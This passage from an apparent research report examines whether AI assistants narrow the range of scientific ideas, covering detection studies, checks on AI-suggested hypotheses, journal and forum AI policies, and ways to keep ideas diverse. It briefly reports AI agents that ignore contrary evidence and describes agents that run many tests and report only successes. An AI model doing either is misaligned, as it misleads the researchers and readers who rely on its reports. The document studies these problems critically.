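The studies define "using AI" differently. Hao and colleagues look for AI methods in titles and abstracts. Castro-Torres and colleagues had a language model extract the methods from each abstract, because a simple word search would also count papers that only discuss or criticize AI. Kusumegi and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues look for the style of AI-assisted writing. None of these methods would detect a bee researcher who takes a hypothesis from ChatGPT and writes the paper alone, while the style-based ones might count a researcher as a heavy user for asking ChatGPT to correct the English in a paper based on an original idea.

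The signs of AI writing also change quickly. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve", once a well-known sign of ChatGPT's style, was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Anyone using a detector that relied on such words would wrongly conclude that AI use was declining.

Measures of diversity differ even more, and most of them would miss the change in the bee example. Before the researchers consulted assistants, two picked at random had a 23% chance of studying the same cause. Afterward the chance was about 52%. Now suppose that biology consists of 1,000 fields of equal size and that every one of them narrows in this way. Two random biology papers come from the same field only once in 1,000 times. If papers on the same cause have a distance of 0.70 on Bekkerman and colleagues' scale and all other pairs 0.98, the average distance falls by only

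0.001 × (0.52 − 0.23) × (0.98 − 0.70) ≈ 0.00008

In the data, yearly averages typically differed from a straight line by 0.0003 to 0.0008, so even a severe narrowing within every field would be indistinguishable from this ordinary variation.

Hao and colleagues' measure of knowledge extent might not change either, since it depends only on the most unusual paper, and a few researchers still study inbreeding. Zheng and colleagues' topics are probably too broad to separate mites from forage. Someone who knew the field could detect the narrowing by counting papers on each cause, but that is hard to do for all of science.

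Publication lag matters most for choices of topic. A bee researcher who took an idea from an assistant in early 2024 might get a grant that autumn, spend the summers of 2025 and 2026 in the field and publish in 2027. None of these studies includes papers from after 2025, so they are better at detecting changes in writing and analysis, which show up within months, than at detecting changes in what people decide to study. Most of the papers also date from a time when assistants were much weaker and fewer researchers relied on them for ideas.

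### What the studies can show about cause

Each study compares different groups or periods, and each comparison leaves room for other explanations.

| Comparison | Studies | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that use AI methods and papers that don't | Hao and colleagues; Castro-Torres and colleagues | Scientists choose AI for problems with plenty of data |
| Papers before and after about 2022 | Bao and colleagues; Bekkerman and colleagues; Doron-Arad and Mossel | The pandemic, new journal formats and trends already under way |
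| Scientists who start using AI and similar non-users | Kusumegi and colleagues | People may adopt AI when they are about to write more anyway |
| Scientists with more and fewer signs of AI writing | Zheng and colleagues | Frequent users already explored more |
| Authors in English-dominant and other countries | *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* | Other changes may have affected the two groups differently |

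The Bing comparison provides the strongest causal evidence, but only about what people read. The before-and-after studies can show whether the literature changed, and a break in the trend soon after ChatGPT's release is a reason to suspect AI. But they can't separate the effect of AI-suggested ideas from the effects of AI-assisted writing, faster analysis or other events of the same years. An unbroken trend doesn't rule out an effect, because AI could narrow some fields while helping people explore others.

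A more direct test would be to give some randomly chosen research groups an assistant that suggests topics, and then compare what all the groups study over several years. Many groups would need to use the same assistant, because we can detect a loss of variety only by comparing their choices.

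## Checking ideas before a community adopts them

A community needn't wait for such an experiment before it starts checking the ideas its members take from assistants. Suppose an assistant tells a bee researcher that mites are behind the region's colony losses. An explicit check would go roughly like this:

1. State the claim so that it can fail. "Mites matter" can't fail, but "mites cause half of the winter losses" can.
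2. Work out what would refute it. If 30% of colonies die each winter and mites cause half of those deaths, colonies kept almost free of mites should lose about 15%. If they lose 28%, the claim is wrong.
3. Trace the sources. The assistant may cite five studies, of which three use the same survey of hives and one doesn't exist.
4. Look for the strongest objection. Poor forage might weaken colonies first and let mites multiply in them afterward, so dying hives would be full of mites that had killed very few of them.
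5. Test it. Because of that objection, the researcher should choose at random which hives to treat for mites. With 200 treated and 200 untreated colonies, a difference of 15 percentage points would very probably show up.
6. Record the outcome, including a failure, so that the next person who gets the same suggestion can find it.

People and AI systems both easily skip the second step. Bisht and colleagues describe it as asking what the evidence would look like if the hypothesis were wrong, which scientists learn to do even when they like a result. They cite Ríos-García and colleagues (2026), who examined more than 25,000 runs of AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of cases. An assistant is therefore a poor choice to carry out the whole check on its own suggestion.

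AI may be much better at the third and fourth steps. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter argues that reasoning as a group is mostly a matter of checking where a claim came from, what other claims it depends on, and what the best arguments are on each side. Much of this is clerical, and AI can do far more of it than people have time for. An assistant could look up all five studies in minutes, and the bee researcher could then open them to confirm what it found.

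### How much a check improves the odds

Suppose a community collects 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are good, and a check passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then 40 good ideas and 190 bad ones pass, so only about 17% of the ideas that pass are good. The table shows the effect of adding a second check with the same pass rates.

| | Good ideas left | Bad ideas left | Share that are good |
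|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One check | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Second check, independent of the first | 32 | 38 | 46% |
| Second check that repeats the first verdict half the time | 36 | 114 | 24% |
| Second check that always repeats the first verdict | 40 | 190 | 17% |

A second check that makes all the same mistakes as the first catches no new errors but still makes people more confident. Even a check that repeats the first verdict only half the time loses most of the benefit of an independent one. Different models tend to make the same errors, so asking a second assistant to review the first one's idea will often have this weakness.

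One strict check can replace two loose ones. If a check passes 80% of the good ideas but only 5% of the bad ones, 46% of the ideas that pass are good. That is the same share as after two independent checks, but 40 good ideas pass instead of 32. A field trial may come close to this standard, but reading proposals probably doesn't. Si and colleagues' reviewers agreed with one another about 56% of the time. A check with that accuracy, passing 56% of the good ideas and 44% of the bad ones, would raise the share of good ideas only from 5% to 6%.

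### When checking is cheap and when it isn't

The danger of a wrong idea depends largely on how long it takes to check. If two researchers adopt the idea each month, about 70 will have adopted it by the end of a three-year check, whereas a one-day check would stop nearly all of them.

Checking an idea takes relatively little work in mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map must undo it. In 2026 the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample in three dimensions. To check a counterexample, a reader confirms that the stretching factor is the same nonzero number everywhere and that two different points land in the same place. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that this counterexample is extremely quick to verify, although brute force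 would have been very unlikely to find it.

Longer proofs can also be easy to check if someone writes them in a language that a computer can verify. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question, which had been open since the late 1970s, is whether a quantity called the permanent is fundamentally harder to compute than its close relative, the determinant. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim they have in mind.

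Even after a proof passes checking, a community can still have work to do to understand it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189* reports that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics at once, after an average of three hours of computing on each. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who says that the issue is human understanding as well as correctness, and that AI is sometimes very bad at conveying that understanding. A website called Hexagon now collects "pre-preprints", AI-written papers that people still need to verify and understand. A proof also doesn't show that its theorem was worth proving, so even perfect checking would not protect a field's priorities.

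Outside mathematics, checks take longer and are less conclusive. The first three rows of the table follow Bisht and colleagues, and the others are rough guesses.

| What people want to check | How | Time | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Proof checker | Seconds | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Whether a new battery material is stable | Quantum-mechanical calculation | Hours | The calculation gives only a proxy for stability |
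| Whether anyone can make the material | Attempt in a laboratory | Up to months | Someone must interpret the result |
| Whether mites cause half of colony losses | Field trial | One or more years | Whether it also holds in other regions |
| Whether a policy or strategy works | Adopt it and watch | Years | What would have happened without it |
| Whether a philosophical argument is sound | Criticism | No natural end | Whether its premises are true |

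In materials science, AI can suggest candidates far faster than laboratories can check them. The AI system GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. When its developers published the list, laboratories had independently made 736 of them, or about one in 3,000. Bisht and colleagues cite a later review by Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), which judged whether the proposed structures were new, could be made and would be useful, and found that the overwhelming majority failed at least one of these criteria.

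Even a laboratory result can be hard to interpret. Ding and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that made dozens of new compounds, though other researchers later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. They also looked at nine systems that ran the whole research cycle by themselves. In seven, the check inside the cycle was a mechanical rerun. Only one system had a check that outside evidence had validated, and that system was built before language models.

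In strategy and philosophy, a community may have no way to test an idea, which leaves it mostly with the first, third and fourth steps of the check. These steps catch vague claims and bad citations, but they don't work well against the kind of inadequate yet extremely convincing safety plan Demski describes, because the people looking for objections may be the ones it has convinced.

### Getting people to think before they accept

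A community can also change how its members use assistants. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that force people to think before they accept AI advice. One showed the AI's suggestion only if the person asked for it, another made people decide for themselves first, and the third made them wait for the suggestion. The 199 participants had to make meals lower in carbohydrates. They accepted wrong suggestions significantly less often with these designs than when they were only shown the suggestion and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others. A company that sells assistants has little reason to adopt a feature that customers dislike, so communities may have to adopt these practices themselves.

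Learning the right answer seems to help people judge AI suggestions. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, this feedback taught participants which assistant to trust, whereas a forced pause might just make people accept fewer suggestions, good or bad. Payments and fines are a weaker remedy, since they only partly undid the harm in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments.

Whether general caution helps depends on how often the advice is right. If an assistant is right 75% of the time, a habit that makes people reject 5% more of its good advice must also make them reject 15% more of its bad advice to break even. If only 5% of its research ideas are good, a habit that makes people reject 19% more of the good ideas would break even by making them reject 1% more of the bad ones. This assumes that missing a good idea is no worse than accepting a bad one, but in research one success can be worth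 many failures. Even so, people should probably be much more cautious about an assistant's research ideas than about its answers to factual questions.

### Registering AI hypotheses in advance

An AI system that tests ideas by itself can also mislead readers by running many tests and reporting only the successes. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 false hypotheses overnight, each with a 5% chance of looking true by luck. About 50 will look true. Readers who see only those 50 will think the agent has made many discoveries, when seeing all 1,000 results would have led them to correctly suspect chance.

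Bisht and colleagues propose a public repository where AI systems must register each hypothesis before running any simulation or laboratory test. Researchers already have to preregister clinical trials, but in most other fields the extra work puts them off. An AI system could register hypotheses with trivial effort as an automatic step in its program, so anyone who left that step out would be doing so deliberately.

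The repository would also record failures, which journals rarely publish, and there is some evidence that such records are valuable. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a model on a laboratory's unpublished failed experiments. The model chose better conditions for making certain new crystals than experienced chemists did. Keeping such records is also feasible. According to Ding and colleagues, the "robot scientists" that studied yeast two decades ago already logged their hypotheses in machine-readable form.

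Bisht and colleagues also see the repository as a way to address homogenization. Developers could use the registered hypotheses to train models to propose different ones, and a funder could see that 71 proposals were about mites before paying for any of them. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest this could work, since their agents covered many more tasks when they could see earlier proposals.

No such repository exists yet, so its effects are unknown. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to agree on a central one and get people to comply. An agent's owner could also run the tests first and then register only the hypotheses that passed. A larger gap is that the rule would cover only automated systems. A researcher who gets the mite hypothesis from a chat with an assistant and then does the fieldwork in person would not have to register it unless the field required preregistration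 from everyone.

### What the new rules check

Journals, conferences and forums have introduced many rules about AI since 2025. Most limit how much people submit, test whether they understand what they submit, or govern who writes the text. Hardly any address where an idea came from or whether it is right.

Since October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv has let each person submit at most two papers a month and have at most three under consideration at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap. In September, arXiv had received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors send in many poor papers and take up far more than their share of the volunteer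 moderators' time (quoted in Gault, 2026).

The limit has not reduced the total number of submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September. RMF24's figures show growth of 51% in the year to September, or about 3.5% a month, so October's rise was close to the existing trend. One month is very little evidence, though, and the total may be the wrong thing to measure. The limit could have stopped a few people from sending in ten papers each, as intended, while thousands of new authors sent one each and raised the total.

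Since May 2026, arXiv has also threatened a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) gives examples such as nonexistent references and leftover comments from the model. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The ban is aimed at people who haven't read their own papers, so it wouldn't affect a researcher who checked every reference but still picked the wrong hypothesis.

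STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, tests whether authors understand the papers they submit. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the conference does this because AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each author can submit at most five papers, all public and under the authors' names. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

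In the video, authors have to explain why the problem matters and how the result relates to earlier work, which may be difficult for someone who took both the problem and the proof from a model. The video can't show whether the proof is correct, but requiring it is one of the few ways to test whether anyone thought about the choice of question. It also adds little work for reviewers, who don't have to watch it. The developers of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, adopted a similar principle. Phoronix's *LLVM Adopts "Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions* reports that contributors must review any AI-written code before asking others to look at it, and must be able to answer questions about it.

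Submissions to STOC roughly doubled despite its limit of five papers, though there might have been even more without the new rules. The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 in November, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years and the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had expected. It is too early to tell whether the videos help, because decisions are not due until February 1, 2027, according to STOC's *Call for Papers*.

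Limits on authors can also exclude people with good ideas. For 2027, the machine learning conference ICLR lets each author submit up to 20 papers, but only one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field. A newcomer with one good idea can still submit it. But if mathematics journals judged papers by the author's record, they might well have turned away Liam Price, who had no advanced degree when he solved Erdős's problem with GPT-5.4.

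Online forums have focused on wording. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, requires authors to put AI-written text in labeled blocks and automatically rejects posts with too much of it outside those blocks. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* explains that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes, which AI text can't provide. The rule exempts facts and arguments that an author found with AI help and then put into their own words. It therefore protects readers from being misled about an author's beliefs, but it doesn't stop everyone on a forum from getting their arguments from the same assistant.

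Experience at the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, suggests that people can't be relied on to report their own AI use. In May 2026 the forum began requiring authors to disclose AI writing, according to *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026). Some people who had hardly used AI added needless disclosures, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July the moderators dropped the requirement and began labeling posts automatically with an AI-writing detector.

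One commenter objected that the forum was checking the wrong thing, because a person could accept an AI's mistaken research and restate it in their own words, while a carefully checked post might get a label. Another replied that readers can judge an argument and vote bad research down, but can't tell whose words they are reading. The second commenter was right that readers can't tell whose words they are reading, but too optimistic about voting, given how little Si and colleagues' expert reviewers could tell from untested ideas.

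### Who will do the checking

The main objection to these checks is that people don't have time for them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and Britain, who reported that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing.

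These are scientists' impressions. A longer list of hypotheses does no harm by itself, but it affects how people choose what to test. A laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a year will test half of a list of 20 but only a tenth of a list of 100. It has to pick that tenth by how promising the hypotheses look, and assistants have an advantage in making hypotheses look promising.

Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's limit on similar grounds. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now get from a question to a result in days, but under the limit, the amount of science that enters the record depends on how much time volunteers can spare. Avasthi is right that the limit restricts papers without regard to their quality. But if nobody has time to check the extra papers, accepting them only moves the backlog from moderators to readers.

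AI could supply much of the missing capacity. STOC lets reviewers use language models to check proofs and look up earlier work, as long as they make the judgments themselves. Buzzard told RMF24 that going through each day's new papers has become impossible without AI tools to pick out the most valuable ones. Using such tools is reasonable for any one mathematician, but if they select for the same qualities as the tools that suggested the papers' ideas, the result is close to the case in the last row of the screening table, where the second check repeats the first.

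A community with limited time may do better to check fewer ideas more thoroughly. Suppose each check takes a day and the community has 1,000 days. Checking 1,000 ideas once leaves 230, of which 40 are good. In the same time, the community could check 813 ideas and give those that pass a second, independent check, which leaves 57, of which 26 are good. If every idea that passes then takes a year of work, the first plan takes nearly six years of work for each good idea and the second about two. However, the second plan discards 187 ideas unread. If the community picks those 187 at random, it loses a similar share of each kind of idea, but if it lets an assistant drop the least promising ones, the forage hypotheses will probably be among the first to go.

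## Keeping the sources of ideas diverse

Even a perfect check can only filter the ideas that are proposed, so it won't help the bee researchers if nobody proposes forage. A community can also protect its supply of ideas at any stage, from when a researcher starts a chat with an AI to when a funder divides its budget.

### Thinking before asking

One easy way to keep ideas diverse is for people to write down their own before they ask an assistant, and then compare the two lists. In *Timing Matters* (2025), 60 people had to think of arguments for a claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of illness. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half first had to write at least three ideas of their own. The second group's ideas overlapped less with the model's, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.90. This group also produced more ideas, 5.6 on average compared with 3.9, though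 that difference could be due to chance. The task took them a little over two minutes longer.

The overlap score rises with the number of AI ideas a person receives, so people would score lower just by asking the model for fewer. The experiment also measured how varied each person's own ideas were and found no significant difference. It did not measure how much people's ideas differed from one another's, which is what a community needs to know.

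Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, measured variety across 644 people who wrote metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked without AI, some saw five AI-written metaphors before writing each of their own, and some wrote their own metaphor and then got AI help only with the sentence explaining it. People who saw AI metaphors first wrote metaphors that were significantly more alike than those written without AI. The metaphors were not significantly more alike when people used AI only for the explanation, although the explanations drifted toward a common style. This is good evidence for keeping AI out of the first stage, when people come up with ideas, but the study didn't test what happens when people write their own ideas and then look at the assistant's.

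Independent raters found the metaphors that people wrote with AI ideas more fitting and better explained, so individuals have a reason to skip thinking for themselves. A group that wants its members to think first may have to require this, for instance by collecting everyone's ideas before a meeting.

Thinking before asking AI also takes time, and a bee researcher with a grant deadline tomorrow will probably ask first. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared people who got AI help early, late or throughout while they wrote an essay. With enough time, late help worked best, and the essays were less one-sided than those written without AI. Under time pressure, late help did little, and people who had AI from the start wrote the best essays.

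People can also bias an assistant's suggestions by telling it their own ideas first. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which an AI system gave its opinion on a diagnosis either before or after the clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% when it answered first. Researchers should therefore leave their own list of ideas out of the first question. If someone writes "I suspect poor forage", the assistant may suggest forage too, and they may mistake its answer for independent support.

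### Getting more varied answers from a model

An assistant that suggests mites as the cause to almost everyone may still be able to list the alternatives. A user can ask it for several causes with a probability for each. If the probabilities match how researchers' own opinions divide, and each researcher uses them to pick a cause at random, the field keeps its variety. This fails if the probabilities are as lopsided as the assistant's usual answers, or if people ignore the random pick and choose the most probable cause. Ordinary preference training scores each answer by itself, but developers could aim for the same variety by rewarding a set of answers for covering different good options.

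Some changes to a prompt's wording help more than others. In *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), prompts that told a model to make associations across subjects produced more varied ideas than prompts that didn't. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), giving a model a character to play made it more likely to stay with the same kinds of idea over a series of ten. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this tendency in models but made no difference in people.

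The form of the conversation also seems to affect how diverse ideas remain. An exploratory analysis in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared people's ideas before and after they refined them with a model. The ideas moved closer to the group's average when the model led the work or made suggestions, but not when the exchange was built on questions. A researcher with a half-formed forage study might therefore do better to ask the assistant for questions about it than for an improved version.

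Pooling different companies' models is another option, but the evidence on it conflicts. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that pooling nearly restores human-level variety in product ideas, whereas Bisht and colleagues found only a small gain from replacing one model with ten. The difference may come from the tasks, since a request for a new product allows almost any idea, while Bisht's models all had to start from a gap in the same paper.

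### Searching where researchers don't look

A more ambitious method looks for ideas that make sense but that nobody in the field is likely to propose. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, built such a system for research on language models. It works like this:

1. A language model reads 16,068 papers and extracts short statements of the methods they use. A program groups these into 273 recurring building blocks, called idea atoms. The average paper contains three or four.
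2. A second model learns which atoms tend to appear in the same paper. It can then give any combination a coherence score.
3. A third model learns which atoms tend to belong to the same author. It does this by splitting each author's atoms into two groups and learning to match them up again. For any new combination, it then estimates how close the nearest authors' past work comes. A combination that is close to several authors counts as available, and one that is far from them as unavailable.
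4. The system scores all 3.35 million combinations of three atoms with

*F* = (1 − β) × *z*_C + β × *z*_U

where *z*_C is coherence and *z*_U is unavailability, both in standard deviations from the average. Artiles and colleagues set β to 0.7, which favors unusual combinations.

5. Claude Opus 4.7 turns each of the 300 highest-scoring combinations into a short proposal.

With invented scores, a version for bee research might rank three combinations as follows.

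| Combination | Coherence | Unavailability | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mite counts, hive photographs, counting software | 2.0 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| Forage maps, hive weights, records of farm sales | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Inbreeding, hive paint, traffic noise | −3.0 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The forage study wins, but the nonsensical combination also beats the mite study, so a lot depends on the choice of β.

Artiles and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score. They counted two ideas as similar if they shared atoms, which avoids comparing embeddings of the proposals' text.

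| Source of 300 ideas | Effective number of distinct ideas |
|---|---|
| Claude, 300 separate requests | 56.5 |
| Gemini, 300 separate requests | 97.4 |
| Gemini, one request for all 300 | 182.7 |
| Claude, one request for all 300 | 197.9 |
| The new method | 225.2 |
| Random combinations | 250.4 |

Asking Claude for all 300 ideas in a single request, so that it generated each idea with the earlier ones in context, brought more than four-fifths of the new method's gain over separate requests. This may be the most useful result, because researchers who each consult Claude alone are making separate requests. They could instead make one joint request for a long list and divide up the entries, which would take almost no extra effort. The ideas from single requests still overlapped more than the new method's, and nobody rated their quality separately.

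The new method's ideas and those Claude gave when asked separately received the same average quality score, 4.03, from ten raters with postgraduate degrees. Random combinations scored 3.75 and Gemini's ideas 3.68. Claude wrote up all the proposals, and it may be able to make almost any combination sound reasonable. An automated system then ran preliminary experiments on ten ideas from each source, and a language model compared the reports. The new method's ideas did best, Claude's came second, and the random combinations came far behind. The Stanford studies also found that trying ideas revealed differences that reading them had not.

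Artiles and colleagues also rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and had it pick 10,000 of 1.14 million combinations. When it ranked combinations by coherence alone, its picks included 762 of the 2,424 that appeared in 2025 papers, compared with 21 expected by chance. Only 29 of the 762 had not appeared in any earlier paper. Raising β to 0.4 reduced the total to 453 but increased the number of new combinations to 40. At 0.9, the system found none. Moderately favoring less familiar combinations thus helped the system anticipate new ones, though a combination that nobody published within a year isn't necessarily a bad one.

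The method can only recombine ideas that are already in the literature, and it can't distinguish a direction that researchers have overlooked from one they avoid because it is dangerous. Two of its developers also co-founded a company that makes research tools. If every bee researcher started at the top of the same ranked list, they would all study forage maps and farm sales.

### Giving different people different advice

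Fazelpour and colleagues tested two ways to vary the advice in their simulation, where scientists work on projects made of linked choices and an AI system advises on half of those choices. With randomized advice, the system copies its half of the choices from a scientist picked at random from the top 10%, instead of always from the best scientist. With personalized advice, it considers the whole project of the scientist who asks and recommends the one choice in its half that would improve the project most.

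Randomized advice helped only when the two halves of the problem were fairly separate. It then preserved the benefits of AI even with heavy use, and it slightly outperformed personalized advice when the halves were completely separate. When the halves depended more on each other, it was useless or harmful, much like uniform advice. Advice from a randomly chosen successful project is no more likely to fit a particular team than advice from the most successful one.

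Personalized advice helped across a much wider range of problems, and the earlier example of eight bee projects shows why. Suppose again that the AI advises on site and duration but not on topic. If a team plans to study forage on farms for one summer, the AI advises it to stay for four summers, which raises the project's value from 0.4 to 0.9. Personalized advice doesn't help a team studying mites at the apiary for one summer, because no single change improves its project.

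In the simulation, moderate use of personalized advice kept the community about as diverse as it would have been without AI, or slightly more so. The advice helped least on completely separable problems, probably because a series of small improvements leaves teams stuck on the nearest peak. To see whether the fit of the advice or its small steps made the difference, Fazelpour and colleagues also tested an AI that copied another scientist's whole set of AI-related choices, picking the set that best suited the person asking. It too did much better than uniform advice, so fit matters even without small steps.

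Communities also gained much more when scientists focused their own exploration on the choices the AI couldn't help with. With every kind of advice, performance rose with AI use up to a point and then fell. Fazelpour and colleagues suggest that institutions could limit how often people consult such systems.

Real institutions would face difficulties that the simulation leaves out. The simulated AI has access to every detail of a project and predicts the effect of each change perfectly, though occasional errors reduced its benefits only slightly. To provide that much detail, a real bee laboratory would have to write down things that people rarely record, such as which farmers let researchers return and who can handle an aggressive hive. Real scientists also have beliefs, which the simulated ones lack. An assistant told that a researcher has spent ten years on forage might give good advice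 about it, or might just say what the researcher hopes to hear.

### How many models are enough

Variety among models may matter too, because new models are trained partly on text that older ones generated. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West asked whether it is better to train one model on all the available text or several models on parts of it. They divided a fixed collection of text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small language model. Each copy was trained on its share and then generated new text. Hodel and West mixed the new text together, divided it equally again and repeated the process for ten rounds, measuring each round how well the models predicted real text.

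A single model did best at first because it had learned from the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. Four models did best on average over ten rounds, but the best number of models kept rising when the experiment ran for 20 rounds. With a model almost three times as large, the best number was 16, the most that Hodel and West tried. Adding 10% real text in every round slowed the decline, especially for the single model, but hardly changed the best number.

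These results are hard to apply to today's assistants, which may be ten thousand times as large. Dividing the text also gives each model less AI writing to learn from, which helps once that writing has become poor, though further tests suggest that this doesn't explain the whole effect. The models were scored on how well they predict ordinary text, which is weak evidence of whether they would suggest different hypotheses. They also differed because they had trained on different text. Commercial assistants train on much of the same text, so four brands may add far less variety than four of the experiment's models.

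Hodel and West measure the variety of a set of models with the Vendi score's formula, replacing the eigenvalues with the models' shares. If four assistants each serve a quarter of a community, the result is 4. If one serves 85% and the other three serve 5% each, the result is only 1.8, even though the calculation treats the four as completely different. A community can therefore have several assistants to choose from and still get most of its ideas from one.

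Hodel and West suggest that governments monitor how similar models are and subsidize specialized ones that learn from less common data. US law already does something similar in banking by exempting credit unions from federal tax, which helps preserve a mix of institutions. However, the models with the smallest shares of text in the experiment performed worst at first, so a bee laboratory that chose a specialized assistant might have to accept weaker answers now for a benefit that other people receive years later.

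### People as a source of variety

So far, models have not replaced the variety that comes from having different people. Dong and Yakura gave three models personas based on their participants' real backgrounds and had them do the same metaphor-writing task. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, including the people who had received AI ideas. The most varied simulation reached about 75% of the variety of people working without AI. Increasing the models' randomness helped a little, but one model eventually produced gibberish as it was raised.

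People whose first language wasn't English wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers did. This advantage was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas, but it remained when AI only helped with the explanations. Tentatively, the most varied metaphors came from people who worked with the AI in their own language and translated at the end. A Polish bee researcher could try this by asking for ideas in Polish and translating the proposal into English only when it is nearly finished. The texts were very short, though, and research ideas may depend less on language than metaphors do.

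In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) had 73 social scientists and 25 language models predict which features of academic papers are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality, and explain why. On a scale from 0 (no agreement with the data) to 1 (perfect agreement), the average person scored 0.41 and the average model 0.42 on the simpler predictions about race. Pooling each group's predictions raised the score to 0.58 for people but only to about 0.48 for models. People's predictions differed more, so pooling them canceled more of the errors.

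The models and people differed even more in their theories than in their predictions. Between 92% and 100% of the models' theories fell into a dense central group, compared with 10% to 32% of the people's. Yet raters who didn't know the source preferred the models' theories, which contained more causes and longer chains of reasoning. Raters liked these features, but they were not associated with more accurate predictions. A committee that chose the best-looking theories would therefore throw away much of the variety that made the pooled human predictions better.

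### Funding a spread of approaches

A community can also fund a range of approaches to keep them going. One proposal from the AI safety field is that funders put some, but not most, of their money into a broad portfolio of approaches, so that the field can change direction quickly if its main approach fails.

The bee example shows how little a field can give up by doing this. Suppose each team has a 5% chance of establishing the main cause of the losses if it is studying that cause, and that the teams succeed or fail independently. The table compares the field as the assistants left it with one in which a funder moves nine teams from mites to forage.

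| Main cause | Chance of finding it with 71 mite teams and 6 forage teams | Chance with 62 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Mites | 97% | 96% |
| Forage | 26% | 54% |

If the cause must be one or the other, the move is worthwhile unless the funder is more than about 95% sure that the cause is mites. The case for moving teams is probably stronger in practice, because 71 teams with similar methods will often fail for the same reason.

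The AI safety proposal also calls for people to monitor whether the community is drifting. They would need a baseline, which could come from lists of ideas that members write before consulting an assistant. If 15% of those lists put forage first but only 6% of projects study it, the monitors could report a specific gap. The proposal is based on judgment, not on trials showing that such monitors change anything.

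Another suggestion is to fund work that models do badly. The simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues supports this, since communities gained more when people explored what the AI couldn't. They add that if the worst shortages are in work AI can't do, a community should consider paying for that work directly before spending more on AI. In the earlier example of unequal speeds, AI cut a mite study to 6 months but a forage study only to 10.5, of which 10 were fieldwork. Hiring enough field assistants to cut the fieldwork to 5.5 months would bring the forage study down to 6 months as well.

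Some members can also keep rival theories under consideration. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated scientists choosing between two historical theories of burning. In one, burning things release a substance called phlogiston and should get lighter. In the other, they take up oxygen and should get heavier. Each scientist considered both theories and assigned each a probability. Half could measure only gas and half only weight, and the weight measurements favored oxygen. When the scientists told one another only what each theory predicted, those who measured gas kept favoring phlogiston. Both groups came to favor oxygen when the scientists also shared how strongly they favored each theory.

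For comparison, Hallgren and colleagues simulated scientists who had a single set of estimates and no rival theories. These scientists could adjust their numbers but could not recognize when a different explanation fit better. A bee researcher who thinks only in terms of mites might keep revising the estimated damage per mite when the actual problem is forage. However, the simulation doesn't show that unpopular theories are worth protecting, because both theories stayed available throughout and nobody had to choose between experiments. The long-neglected bacterial theory of stomach ulcers is better evidence for that.

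### When variety costs too much

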